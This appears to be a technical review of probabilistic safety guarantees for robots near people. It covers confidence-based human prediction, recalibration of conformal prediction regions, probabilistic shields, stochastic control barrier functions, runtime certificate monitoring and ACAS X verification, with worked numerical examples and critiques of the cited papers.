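In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), the robot infers β while it watches the person. The paper calls β "model confidence" instead of the traditional "rationality coefficient", because a person who steps around spilled coffee is not irrational, even if the robot's model doesn't include the spill. Model confidence is unrelated to the confidence level 1 − δ of a bound computed from data.

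After each observed step, the robot multiplies its belief in each value of β by the probability that value gave to the step, then rescales the results to add up to 1. About ten values of β are enough in practice. Suppose the robot considers only β = 10 and β = 0.05 and starts with even odds. If the person chooses the direct route five times in a row, the belief in β = 10 rises to 97%. A single detour then lowers it to 0.3%. To predict the person's future positions, the robot averages over its belief in β, so a poor fit quickly spreads the prediction over a larger area. The method also gives old observations less weight over time, so confidence can recover.

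The robot in the main example is a small drone. Its planner uses a simplified model in which the drone can change velocity instantly. An existing method called FaSTrack computes in advance a box that always contains the real drone's deviation from the plan, as long as disturbances such as wind stay within an assumed limit. The planner enlarges the forbidden area around the person by this box and rejects any planned position that has more than a 1% probability of being inside the enlarged area.

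In the experiment, 16 people each walked through three set-ups, giving 48 recorded paths. A simulated drone then crossed the same space while the computer replayed each path. When people walked straight to a known goal, the drone performed about the same whether it inferred β or used a fixed value of 0.05 or 10. When they had to avoid a coffee spill that was not in the model, the drone that inferred β kept a greater distance than the other two and arrived sooner. In the third set-up, people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one. The distances were similar for all three methods, but inferring β saved several seconds. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real drone around a walking person.

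### What the certificate assumes

If the model of the person and the limit on disturbances are right, the collision probability at each moment is no higher than computed. The planner estimates the risk of a whole path by the highest risk at any one moment, which is only a lower bound. By the union bound, the planner could accept a path of 20 moments with a collision probability as high as 20%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic but argue that constant replanning corrects underestimated risks in time. Their argument is plausible for a person who walks steadily, but it is not a proof, so their claim that the paths are collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability" is too strong.

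The 1% rule can also make an uncertain robot less careful. The drone must stay out of a 0.3-metre square around the person, in a room 3.66 metres square. If the person is equally likely to be anywhere in the room, any given drone position has a 0.67% chance of being inside that square, so without the tracking margin every position would pass the check. This may be one reason the drone with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people avoiding the spill than the drone that inferred β did.

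The certificate also assumes that the robot measures positions exactly and that the person does not react to it. The replayed recordings satisfy the second assumption because a recorded person cannot react. Fisac and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for small drones and add that a person who avoids the robot only makes a collision less likely. This is often true, but avoidance can also lead to a collision, as when two people who meet in a corridor step aside in the same direction.

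Later work has mainly criticised errors in the model of the person. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) points out that a wrong assumption about a person's intent can produce confident but incorrect predictions. It also objects that planners typically compute the set of unsafe states for fixed model parameters, even though the robot has to estimate them while it operates. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adjusts the robot's caution using a variant of conformal prediction that limits an average loss instead of a miss rate.

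A goal missing from the robot's model is particularly hard to notice. Suppose the robot knows two goals four metres apart, and the person starts four metres from the line between them and walks straight towards its midpoint. The first metre adds only 13 centimetres to the person's shortest route to either goal. That step is about twice as probable at β = 10 as at β = 0.05, so it raises the robot's confidence in a model that lacks the true goal. The person's movement doesn't become clear evidence against the model until the third metre.

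### Avoiding everywhere a person could go

The worst-case alternative needs no model of intentions, because the robot avoids every position that the person could reach by a given time. In the drone example, the person walks at 1 metre per second and the drone flies at up to 0.25 metres per second along each axis. The person can reach every corner of the room within 2.6 seconds from the middle, and within 5.2 seconds from anywhere else. The positions to avoid therefore fill the whole room before the drone can cross it, which takes almost 15 seconds.

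No plan longer than 5.2 seconds can therefore avoid everywhere the person could be, and neither can hovering. If the person starts two metres away and the drone flees at 0.25 metres per second, the person can still catch it in about 2.5 seconds. The planner then has no permissible plan, even though the person may not intend to chase the drone.

Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, propose a compromise. Their robot considers only the human actions that have at least a chosen probability under its current belief, and treats all of these as equally possible. It computes every position the person could reach through these actions, accounting for how each step would change its belief. Suppose the belief rules out headings more than 45 degrees from straight ahead. After two seconds, a person who may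 also slow down could be anywhere in a quarter disc of 3.1 square metres. Without the restriction, the person could be anywhere in the full disc of 12.6 square metres, which is almost as large as the room.

The method does not need exact probabilities. If the belief gives sufficient probability to every action that is likely under the person's true behaviour, the computed set contains all positions the person can reach through likely actions. However, the method does not bound how often people do something unlikely. In a test where the person walked between two known goals, a robot with an ordinary Bayesian predictor collided with the person, while one using the computed set passed safely. Experiments with a wheeled robot and a human participant supported this result.

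Bansal and colleagues also calculate how long a robot may need to recognise a person's behaviour. In their example, the person walks nearly straight, but the robot initially assigns a 90% probability to random wandering. It takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to assign 90% to the correct behaviour, depending on how informative the person's steps are. Until then, a cautious robot has to allow for both behaviours.

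### A new controller changes the data

The methods described so far either ignore people's reactions to the robot or allow for anything people might do. Calibrated prediction regions also fail to account for how reactions change with the controller, because the calibration data only show how people respond to the controller used during collection. Suppose engineers record pedestrians around a robot that gives everybody two metres of space. The pedestrians ignore it and walk straight, so the prediction errors are small. The engineers therefore use a small prediction region around each pedestrian, which lets the robot pass closer, and people begin to swerve. The prediction errors are now larger than the recorded ones, and the recorded data are no longer exchangeable with the new data.

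Recalibrating under the new controller changes the controller again. Suppose that when the robot uses a radius of r metres, 90% of the prediction errors are below 0.9 − 0.5r. If the robot starts with r = 0, the required radius is 0.9. Using 0.9 reduces the requirement to 0.45, and using 0.45 raises it to 0.675. The values approach 0.6, where the radius in use equals the radius required.

If people react more strongly, so that the required radius is 1.32 − 1.2r, a radius of 0.6 is still consistent, but the process does not settle there. Starting from 0.5, the radius goes to 0.72, 0.46 and 0.77, and the swings keep growing.

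### Recalibrating until the radius settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, study this process in general. Their robot runs its controller, collects new paths, recalibrates the radius and repeats. The convergence theorem uses two sensitivities. The first bounds how much the distribution of paths changes, in Wasserstein distance, per unit change of the radius, and the second bounds how much the calibrated radius changes per unit of that distance. If the product of the two is below 1, the process converges to a single fixed point, at which the controller no longer changes the data. In the examples above, the products are 0.5 and 1.2.

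They also smooth the updates by moving the radius only part of the way to its newly calibrated value. In the second example, moving it 80% of the way reduces the factor from 1.2 to 0.76, so the radius converges.

Binny and Dixit argue that, under mild assumptions, the second sensitivity is at most 1. This seems too optimistic. Suppose 90.5% of people cause an error of 0.1 metres and the rest swerve, causing an error of 1 metre. A radius of 0.1 metres is then enough to cover 90% of people. If another 1% begin to swerve, the radius has to grow to 1 metre. The radius grows by 0.9 metres while the average error grows by only 0.009 metres, so the sensitivity is 100.

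Tests of the method used simulated vehicles that all avoid one another. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used prediction regions, with an allowed miss rate of 15%. In the three-vehicle test, all three used them, with an allowed miss rate of 10%. Success meant reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Method | Collisions, 2 vehicles | Missed forecasts | Success | Collisions, 3 vehicles | Missed forecasts | Success |
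|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regions | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, with retrained predictor | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and far too optimistic with three. Repeated calibration corrected most of each error. Retraining the predictor in each round helped further with three vehicles.

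The guarantee holds only at the fixed point, and the rounds before it can be unsafe. With two vehicles and no retraining, the collision rate was 42.5% without regions, 0% after the first calibration, and then 6.5%, 2.5% and 0.5%. With three vehicles, the stopping rule was met after four rounds, but the radii began to change again when the process continued. Binny and Dixit conclude that this fixed point is unstable, so the theorem's condition probably does not hold there.

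### Limiting how much people can change

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) seek a guarantee for every round of policy updates. They use adversarially robust conformal prediction to account for how people's behavior shifts in response to the next controller.

Let S be the largest distance by which a person's path can change per unit change of the robot's inputs, and let L be the largest change of the inputs per metre of radius. Their product κ = S · L then limits how far paths can shift when the radius changes by one metre. If the current radius is r and the new data require a radius q, the next radius is

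(q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r, and (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

Suppose r is 2 metres, q is 0.8 metres and κ is 0.5. The next radius is 1.2 metres, a reduction of 0.8 metres. This reduction can shift paths by at most 0.4 metres, so the errors the robot has to cover can grow from 0.8 metres to at most 1.2 metres, which the new radius just covers. If the robot cut the radius straight to 0.8 metres, those errors could grow to 1.4 metres.

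The update requires κ < 1, because otherwise enlarging the radius could increase the errors as fast as the radius. The proof of convergence requires κ < 1/3. The first controller must already be safe, and each time the planner must find a permissible plan, which is a fixed sequence of inputs that the robot repeats in every run of a round without reacting to what people do. Under these conditions, each new controller keeps the whole run safe with probability at least 1 − α, with confidence 1 − δ over the data from the previous round. The experiments use 90% safety and 95% confidence per round. If the errors in different rounds are independent, the confidence that 20 successive bounds all hold could be as low as 36%.

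In the first experiment, a simulated car drives past a pedestrian who moves away from it according to a formula. The predictor ignores this reaction. With 1,000 runs per round, the radius settled near 0.78 metres and the regions kept their 90% coverage. When the radius was calibrated only once, at about 0.54 metres, the region almost never contained the pedestrian's whole path. Recalibrating without the extra margin also gave near-zero coverage in the early rounds, but coverage later recovered.

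In the second experiment, a drone flew among five others. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds. κ was 0.6, so the convergence theorem did not apply. All the methods compared, including those without valid guarantees, avoided collisions in every test run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones having been trained to avoid collisions. They also use the largest of the five drones' individual radii and claim that it covers all five at once, but five separate guarantees of 90% imply a joint guarantee of only 50%. The measured coverage nevertheless stayed above 90%.

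### Simulating the response in advance

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, recalibrate before the robot moves instead of afterwards. The robot makes a plan, simulates how the people around it would respond, measures the predictor's errors in the simulation and plans again with the resulting circles. The method is fast enough to run while the robot is operating.

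If the plan and the simulated response have converged, the theorem guarantees that the probability of avoiding everybody is at least 1 − αNT, where α is the miss rate, N is the number of people and T is the number of predicted steps. The main experiment used a miss rate of 5%, ten people and five steps, which gives a bound of −1.5 and so guarantees nothing. With the same number of people and steps, a bound of 90% would require a miss rate of 0.2%.

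The table shows the results for ten people when the robot carries out five steps before replanning. Coverage is the share of forecasts in which a person stayed within the circles for all five steps.

| Method | Coverage | Trips without a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration without the robot | 85% | 99% | 11.4 s |
| Adaptive circles | 91% | 98% | 11.7 s |
| Simulated response | 93% | 98% | 11.1 s |

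Simulating people's response to the robot improved coverage but did not reduce collisions. When the robot replanned at every step, the method that ignored interaction completed all 100 trips and the new one completed 97, a difference that could be due to chance. One round of simulation worked about as well as ten. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the use of the same collision-avoidance algorithm to move the people in both the robot's simulator and the test. They expect real people to require more rounds.

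### Measuring how people respond

Of these methods, only the one by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues guarantees safety in every round, and that guarantee depends on S. They calculate S from Lipschitz constants of the robot's and the people's dynamics, but the value can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For their car and pedestrian, even if the two never come closer than 0.8 metres, the formula gives about 190 metres for each metre per second of change in the car's velocity. At that value, a change of 0.1 metres per second could shift the pedestrian by 19 metres. But the car can push the pedestrian at no more than 1 metre per second for five seconds, so two paths can differ by at most 10 metres.

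They suggest estimating the sensitivities from data instead, by trying several radii and taking the steepest change observed. But S compares the same person, with the same intentions, under two controllers. A simulator can make this comparison by rerunning a scene with the same random numbers, but engineers can't make it with real people because each encounter happens only once. It would be enough to know how the required radius changes between controllers, which engineers can estimate from different people.

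Even then, the data cover only the controllers already tried. A slightly faster car can change whether a pedestrian at the kerb crosses or waits, which changes the pedestrian's path by several metres. No finite S covers such a switch. Across many people, the share who wait may change gradually, but the radius that covers 90% of errors can still jump when that share passes 10%.

Little of the evidence comes from people who could react to a robot.

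| Work | Who moved around the robot | Could they react to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | Recordings of 16 people, and one person in a demonstration | Only in the demonstration |
| Bansal and colleagues | A simulated person and a human participant | The participant could |
| Binny and Dixit | Simulated vehicles | Yes, by planning around it |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | A simulated pedestrian and simulated drones | Yes, by a formula or a learned controller |
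| Huang and colleagues | Simulated pedestrians | Yes, by a collision-avoidance algorithm |

None of the five has measured how real people's paths change when the robot's controller changes. Twenty rounds of 1,000 runs would require 20,000 encounters in the same situation, which would take 40 days at 500 a day. Over that time people might also get used to the robot, so their behaviour could change even if the controller stayed the same.

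## Enforcing safety during operation

A proof about a controller no longer applies once the controller changes, which happens constantly if it keeps learning. The designer can instead leave the main controller unverified and put a safety filter, also called a shield, between it and the machine. The filter checks each proposed input and passes it on if the remaining risk stays within a limit. Otherwise it substitutes another input, usually the closest permissible one.

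Suppose a learned controller runs the room's heater and may propose any input. The filter allows an input only if the chance of leaving the safe set at the next step is at most 0.62%, the lowest risk that any input can achieve from the edge of that set. This condition is equivalent to |x + u| ≤ 0.5.

| Deviation x | Inputs the filter admits |
|---|---|
| 0 | All, from −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 |
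| 0.8 | −0.5 to −0.3 |
| 1 | Only −0.5 |

The filter leaves the learned controller free near the setpoint and takes over completely at the edge of the safe range. But a controller that always heats as much as the filter allows keeps the expected next deviation at 0.5 and has a 46% risk of leaving the safe range within 100 steps.

To keep the risk of the whole run below 1%, the filter could divide that risk equally, allowing about 0.01% per step, which requires |x + u| ≤ 0.256. But if the room is more than 0.756 degrees from the setpoint, even the strongest input leaves an expected deviation above 0.256, so no input passes the filter.

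### When no permissible input is left

A controller that always uses the full allowance of 0.256 has a 0.6% chance of landing in this region at each step, so it gets there in nearly half of all 100-step runs. The constraint limits the risk of the next step but doesn't ensure that a permissible input will exist afterwards.

Predictive controllers with chance constraints, which limit the risk at each planned step, have the same difficulty. If the plan fixes the room's inputs in advance, the disturbances add up, and the standard deviation of the temperature after j steps is 0.2√j degrees. Limiting the risk at each edge to 1% requires a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, which is 0.47 degrees at the first step and 1.04 at the fifth. The margin at the fifth step is larger than the distance from the setpoint to the edge, so no five-step plan satisfies the constraints.

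The usual remedy is to plan with feedback. If the heater cancels half of each departure from the plan, the standard deviation never exceeds 0.231 degrees, and a margin of 0.54 degrees is enough at every step. The plan must leave some heating power free for these corrections.

Even with feedback, the next planning problem may have no solution. When disturbances are bounded, the controller can avoid this by choosing only inputs for which every possible next state has a permissible plan. For example, if |w| never exceeded 0.5, the rule |x + u| ≤ 0.256 would always keep the room temperature within 0.756 degrees of the setpoint, where a permissible input exists. Gaussian disturbances are unbounded, so the controller can't be certain that the next state will have a permissible plan.

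A backup controller takes over when the planner finds no plan. In the room example, the backup can cancel as much of the deviation as the heater allows. If the main controller always uses its full allowance, the risk over 100 steps with this backup is about 1.03%, slightly above the intended 1%. The backup works well here, but a proof must include the risk incurred while the backup is in control.

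### Carrying a risk budget

The filter can avoid the problem by checking, before it admits an input, whether the backup could still keep the run within its risk limit afterwards. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) use this idea to build a shield for finite models with known transition probabilities. The shield stores the run's remaining risk allowance, y. It also needs a function β that gives an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from each state, with β = 1 in unsafe states.

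For each proposed input, the learner also assigns a budget v(s') to every possible next state s'. The shield admits the proposal if

v(s') ≥ β(s') for every s', and E[v(s')] ≤ y.

The budget of the state actually reached becomes the new y. Since y never rises on average and equals 1 after a failure, the probability of failure is at most the initial budget. This is the supermartingale argument behind barrier certificates.

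Suppose the room starts at its setpoint with a risk budget of 1% for 100 steps. Full power carries an immediate risk of 0.62%, which leaves about 0.38% for the remaining steps. At half a degree above the setpoint, that remainder still allows an expected next deviation of about 0.46. If the controller goes to that limit, almost none of the budget is left, and the shield imposes the safest rule from then on. A more moderate controller that keeps the expected deviation within 0.2 uses only about 0.3% over all 100 steps, so the shield never overrides it.

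The filter must track how much of the allowed risk the run has already used. If it allowed another 1% at every step, it would always admit an expected deviation of 0.5, and the risk could again reach 46%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that an earlier probabilistic shield, published by Jansen and colleagues in 2020, provides no formal guarantee for the resulting controller and may violate safety in practice.

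The shield always has a permissible input if β is inductive, meaning that from every safe state, some input keeps the expected next value of β at or below its current value. Ordinary value iteration approaches the lowest risk from below, so stopping it early gives a β that is too small. The shield therefore needs an algorithm that also computes upper bounds. A certificate that varies with the number of remaining steps, such as that of Mazouz and colleagues, satisfies a similar inequality and could supply β without a grid, although they don't propose this use.

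The shield also permits random choices. With a risk budget of 1%, if one input has a remaining risk of 2% and the alternative has none, the learner may choose the riskier input half the time. A shield that checked each input separately would always block the riskier one. Permitting random choices matters for performance because the best safe controller may have to randomize.

### Shields from sampled data

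*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to unknown transition probabilities. The extended method estimates sets of possible probabilities from samples, as in the data-driven abstractions, and requires the expected next budget to stay within y for every distribution in the set. With a stated confidence, all the sets contain the true probabilities, in which case the run's risk stays within its limit during and after learning.

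For example, suppose an input takes the room near the edge with a probability estimated at 0.2 but known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.3. The remaining risk is 2% near the edge and 0.1% elsewhere. The expected risk is 0.48% using the estimate and 0.67% in the worst case. With a budget of 0.5%, a shield that uses the estimate allows the input, but the robust shield blocks it.

The shield can act on a system with continuous states while observing only the current cell of a finite abstraction. A tighter abstraction lets the shield leave the learner more freedom. With four cells, the room's guaranteed safety probability over 100 steps was about 0.83, so β is about 17% and no shield with a budget of 1% exists. With eight cells, β falls to about 0.25%, so the learner can add up to about 0.75 percentage points of risk.

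Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows every controller that is safe for all the probabilities in the estimated sets, so it restricts learning no more than those sets require. In their experiments, the shield kept unknown systems within the risk limit, and the learner's rewards rose as more samples narrowed the sets. With shields based on point estimates, systems could exceed the limit.

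### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function filters inputs without a finite model. It is a function h that is nonnegative exactly on the safe set. One common condition for noisy systems admits an input only if

E[h(x')] ≥ α · h(x),

where α lies between 0 and 1. If h never exceeds B, Ville's inequality bounds the risk over K steps by 1 − α^K · h(x(0))/B.

For the room and h = 1 − x², the condition becomes 0.96 − (x + u)² ≥ α(1 − x²). With α = 0.71, the filter admits every input at the setpoint, but the risk bound for ten steps is 97%. Raising α to 0.96 lowers the bound to 34%, but the filter then admits only u = 0 at the setpoint. The most permissive controller that this filter admits has a true ten-step risk of somewhat over 10%. At the edge, the right-hand side is zero for every α. Because the condition constrains only the average of h, the filter there admits an input that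 gives an expected next deviation of 0.98, and with that input the room leaves the safe set in 46% of cases.

Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, require each input to satisfy h(x') ≥ α · h(x) with probability at least 1 − δ. If such an input exists at every safe state, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. Setting α = 0 gives the per-step filter from the room example.

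If the designer knows only the mean and variance, Cantelli's inequality can replace the exact probability with a bound. For a condition on one edge of the room, the required margin is then √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations. For δ = 0.1, that is 3 standard deviations, compared with 1.28 for Gaussian noise. For δ = 0.0001, it is 100 standard deviations (20 degrees), compared with 3.7 standard deviations for Gaussian noise.

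If the controller knows only an estimate of the state, the estimation error also counts toward the risk limit. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) adds the probability that the estimated value of h falls below a chosen threshold to the probability that the estimation error hides a violation. In the room, one could keep the estimated deviation within 0.8 degrees and allow for an error of 0.2 degrees. If the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees, the probability that it exceeds 0.2 degrees at some point in 100 steps is up to 0.6%, more than half of a 1% risk limit.

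### The claim of safety with probability one

Barrier functions once seemed to give much stronger guarantees in continuous time. Clark's *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) requires the expected rate of change of the barrier function h to be at least −h wherever h is positive, and claims in Theorem 3 that the system then stays safe forever with probability one.

The counterexample of So and colleagues is uncontrolled Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, with x ≥ 0 as the safe set. For h = x, the expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h in the safe set, so the condition holds. Yet a process that starts at 1 with unit variance per unit of time falls below zero within one time unit with probability 0.32 and within 100 time units with probability 0.92.

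The original proof divides time into periods when h is above or below some small level, and argues by induction from one period to the next. The induction covers all of time only if the end times of the periods go to infinity. But Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often immediately after reaching it, so all the switching times coincide and the induction never gets past that moment.

A related kind of function does guarantee safety with probability one. A reciprocal barrier function grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set, and its expected rate of increase must stay limited. Clark's proof for it used the same induction. So and colleagues could neither complete that argument nor find a counterexample, but they proved the theorem in a different way. Applied to 1/h, it gives a corrected condition for h:

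μ − σ²/h ≥ −h² · a(h),

where μ is the expected rate of change of h, σ is the size of its random fluctuations, and a is an increasing function with a(0) = 0. The term σ²/h grows without limit near the edge, and μ has to grow with it.

In continuous time, a room with the same noise would need an inward push of about 4 degrees per step when it is 0.01 degrees from the edge, eight times what the heater can provide. Even an unlimited heater is not enough if its push grows too slowly near the edge. If μ/σ² equals γ/h^p, the system never reaches the edge when p > 1, or when p = 1 and γ ≥ ½. If p < 1 and σ stays above a positive constant, the system reaches the edge with positive probability.

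### Bounds for a finite number of steps

With limited inputs and unbounded noise, a more realistic aim is to bound the risk over a fixed number of steps. Cosner and colleagues use Freedman's inequality, which also takes into account how much h varies. It requires that h never fall more than d below its expected next value and that its variance per step be at most σ². If h does not decrease on average and starts at h₀, the risk over K steps is at most

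(s/(l + s))^(l + s) · e^l, with l = h₀/d and s = Kσ²/d².

The table compares this bound with Ville's for K = 100, h₀ = 5, d = 1 and an upper limit of 10 on h.

| Standard deviation σ | Ville | Freedman |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Freedman's inequality is much better than Ville's bound when the individual steps are small compared with the distance to the edge. It also works when h has no upper limit, as with the distance to an obstacle. Cosner and colleagues use it for a simulated two-legged robot walking around an obstacle, where Ville's bound does not apply.

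Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it violates the limit d. The limit can be restored by cutting the room's noise off at one degree and adding the small probability of exceeding that value to the bound. For h = 1 − x² and the rule that halves the deviation, the resulting ten-step bound is about 0.75, worse than the 0.34 from Ville's inequality. The limit on individual steps is too loose to help here because one disturbance can take the room most of the way to the edge.

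Other barrier functions prove safety probabilities much closer to those seen in simulation. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) divides the state space into pieces. For an unstable two-dimensional linear system with an obstacle, it proves a safety probability of at least 96% over 50 steps, and 99% of simulated runs stayed safe.

### Filters in simulation and on a robot

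Mestres and colleagues compared several barrier-function filters on a simulated four-legged robot in a corridor one metre wide. They ran each filter 400 times. The table gives the average computing time per input and the smallest sideways noise at which the filter found no permissible input.

| Filter | Time | Noise at which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Known mean and upper limit | 3.5 ms | 0.03 |
| Known mean and variance (Cantelli) | 3.8 ms | 0.16 |
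| Average over samples | 3.9 ms | 0.13 |
| Every sample must satisfy the condition | 80 ms | 0.21 |
| Earlier condition on the expected value of h | 3.5 ms | 0.25 |

The filters with fewer violations generally failed at lower noise levels. The earlier condition tolerated the most noise but did not meet the prescribed safety level. All the new filters left the corridor far less often than their bounds allowed, but the bounds were weak. With δ = 0.1 and 20 steps, they guarantee a safety probability of only 0.12.

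The filter that checks every sample used 113 samples. Under the paper's formulas, a stronger guarantee that limits the risk over a whole run to 1% with 99% confidence would require about 34,000, and the filter would have to check all of them at each step. The proof also assumes that the visited states were fixed before the data were drawn, although the data influence the controller and thus where the robot goes. Drawing fresh samples at every step would avoid this problem.

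Mestres and colleagues also sent a real robot across a slanted ramp with slippery plates. The robot consistently slid out of the permitted corridor both without a filter and with a filter that ignored the disturbances. The filter that averages over samples kept it inside in four of five runs. Five runs are enough to show that the filter helps, but at 95% confidence its true success rate could be as low as 34%.

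### Detecting that a certificate no longer holds

Every filter relies on a model, and conditions can change after installation. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that uses a single run to test whether the certificate's value still changes as it should on average. One step isn't enough for this test, because the value of a valid certificate may also rise by chance.

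The monitor therefore places bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each step, chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1 from past observations. After the step it computes

W = (change in the certificate − allowed change) / b,

where b is large enough that W never falls below −1, and multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW. If the certificate's condition holds, W is at most zero on average, so no betting strategy can increase the expected wealth. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

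In one example, a robot climbs a hill in small steps and slips back with probability 0.25. The score W is 0.75 for a slip and −0.25 for a step forward. If the slip probability rises to 0.5, a monitor that stakes everything reaches a wealth of 20 in about 22 steps. If it rises only to 0.3, reaching 20 takes about 470 steps even with the best constant stake.

The choice of stakes matters most when the condition fails only in some states. Suppose an open window makes the room lose an extra 0.2 degrees per step. With the certificate x² and the halving rule, the expected growth at the setpoint is then 0.08, twice the allowed 0.04. But once the temperature has settled, the average change over time is zero, so a monitor that averages over all states does not detect the violation. A monitor that gives more weight to past observations from similar temperatures can detect it.

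Giacobbe and colleagues tested such strategies on 50 runs per setting. The table gives the number of runs with an alarm for each setting. If at least half the runs had an alarm, it also gives the median delay in steps, in brackets.

| Change in the system | All observations equal | Recent ones favoured | Nearby states favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
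| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear system, input 5% too weak | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear system, input 20% too weak | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

The strategy that favours nearby states raised an alarm in 43% of runs with learned controllers under changed dynamics, and the other two strategies did so in about 11%. A delay of 3,043 steps is about two days at one step per minute, so the monitor is useful for a building that runs all winter but not for a guarantee that covers only 100 steps. The lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate still holds, because small violations can go unnoticed for a long time.

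### After an alarm

An alarm means that the model behind the guarantee is probably wrong. The machine may still be safe, because the certificate's condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Giacobbe and colleagues leave the question of how to respond to an alarm to future work.

The obvious response is to switch to a backup controller, but the backup's guarantee may depend on the same model. If the heater has lost a fifth of its strength, full power at the cold edge leaves an expected deviation of 0.6 degrees instead of 0.5, and the risk at the next step is 2.3% instead of 0.6%. The backup's proof should therefore cover a wider range of conditions. Mallik and Žikelić's certificates for unknown constants could provide such a proof if the backup doesn't need to know the constants' values, although their paper does not combine the certificates with a monitor.

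The designer also has to recalculate the remaining risk budget. Inputs that seemed to add 0.01% risk under the old model may have added much more, and the shield's stored value of y no longer bounds the remaining risk. If β under the new model exceeds the remaining budget, the designer has no proof that any controller meets the original limit. The machine then needs a safe way to stop, or its operator has to accept a higher risk while engineers collect new data. A heating system can usually switch to a simple thermostat, but a drone in flight still needs a controller to land it.

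## From a proof about a model to safety in the world

Every bound so far applies to a mathematical model. Whether a machine is as safe as its model depends on five further premises:

1. The model allows for everything the real system can do.
2. The formal requirement captures the harm that people want to avoid.
3. The controller knows the state as accurately as the proof assumes.
4. The software and hardware carry out the controller that the proof covers.
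5. Conditions in operation stay as the proof assumes.

Doubt about these premises limits how much a better proof can help. Suppose an engineer proves a safety probability of 0.999 but thinks there is a 5% chance that some premise is false, in which case the proof guarantees nothing. The engineer can then count on a safety probability of only 0.95 × 0.999, or about 0.949. Raising the proven bound to 0.999999 would increase this to about 0.95, while halving the chance of a false premise would increase it to about 0.974.

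### A decision table for avoiding collisions

Researchers have examined several of these premises in practice for aircraft collision avoidance. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X as the successor to TCAS, the system that large passenger aircraft must carry. TCAS follows fixed rules based on the geometry of the flight paths. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, although TCAS had given both crews instructions. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) treats the accident as evidence that fixed rules cope badly with unexpected pilot responses.

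ACAS X relies on dynamic programming instead. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process in which both aircraft change their climb rates at random and the pilot may react late. In the early version that von Essen and Giannakopoulou analyse, a pilot who receives a first advisory to climb or descend has a one-in-six chance of starting to follow it in each second. The designers assigned a large penalty to a near collision and smaller penalties to alerts and changes of advice. They worked backwards over the last 40 seconds before the aircraft meet and stored the expected total penalty of every advisory in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current state once a second, interpolates between table entries and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The version for large crewed aircraft has become an international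 standard, according to *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019).

Unlike an interval abstraction, this table comes without a sound bound, because a grid with interpolation only approximates the continuous model. For one and the same table, von Essen and Giannakopoulou calculated a near-collision probability of 4.9 in 10,000 on one grid and 2.9 in 10,000 on a much finer one. About 39 million simulated encounters gave roughly 2.5 in 10,000. (All the encounters began on a likely collision course, so these are not risks per flight.)

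### Aircraft that do not fly straight

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires developers to demonstrate that a formal model is valid for its operating environment. The proofs for ACAS X show how hard this is.

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the development team and used a second model, with continuous equations of motion and no probabilities. For each advisory, they derived a formula for the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near collision (coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft). They proved the formulas correct with a theorem prover, then compared them with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 combinations of grid values.

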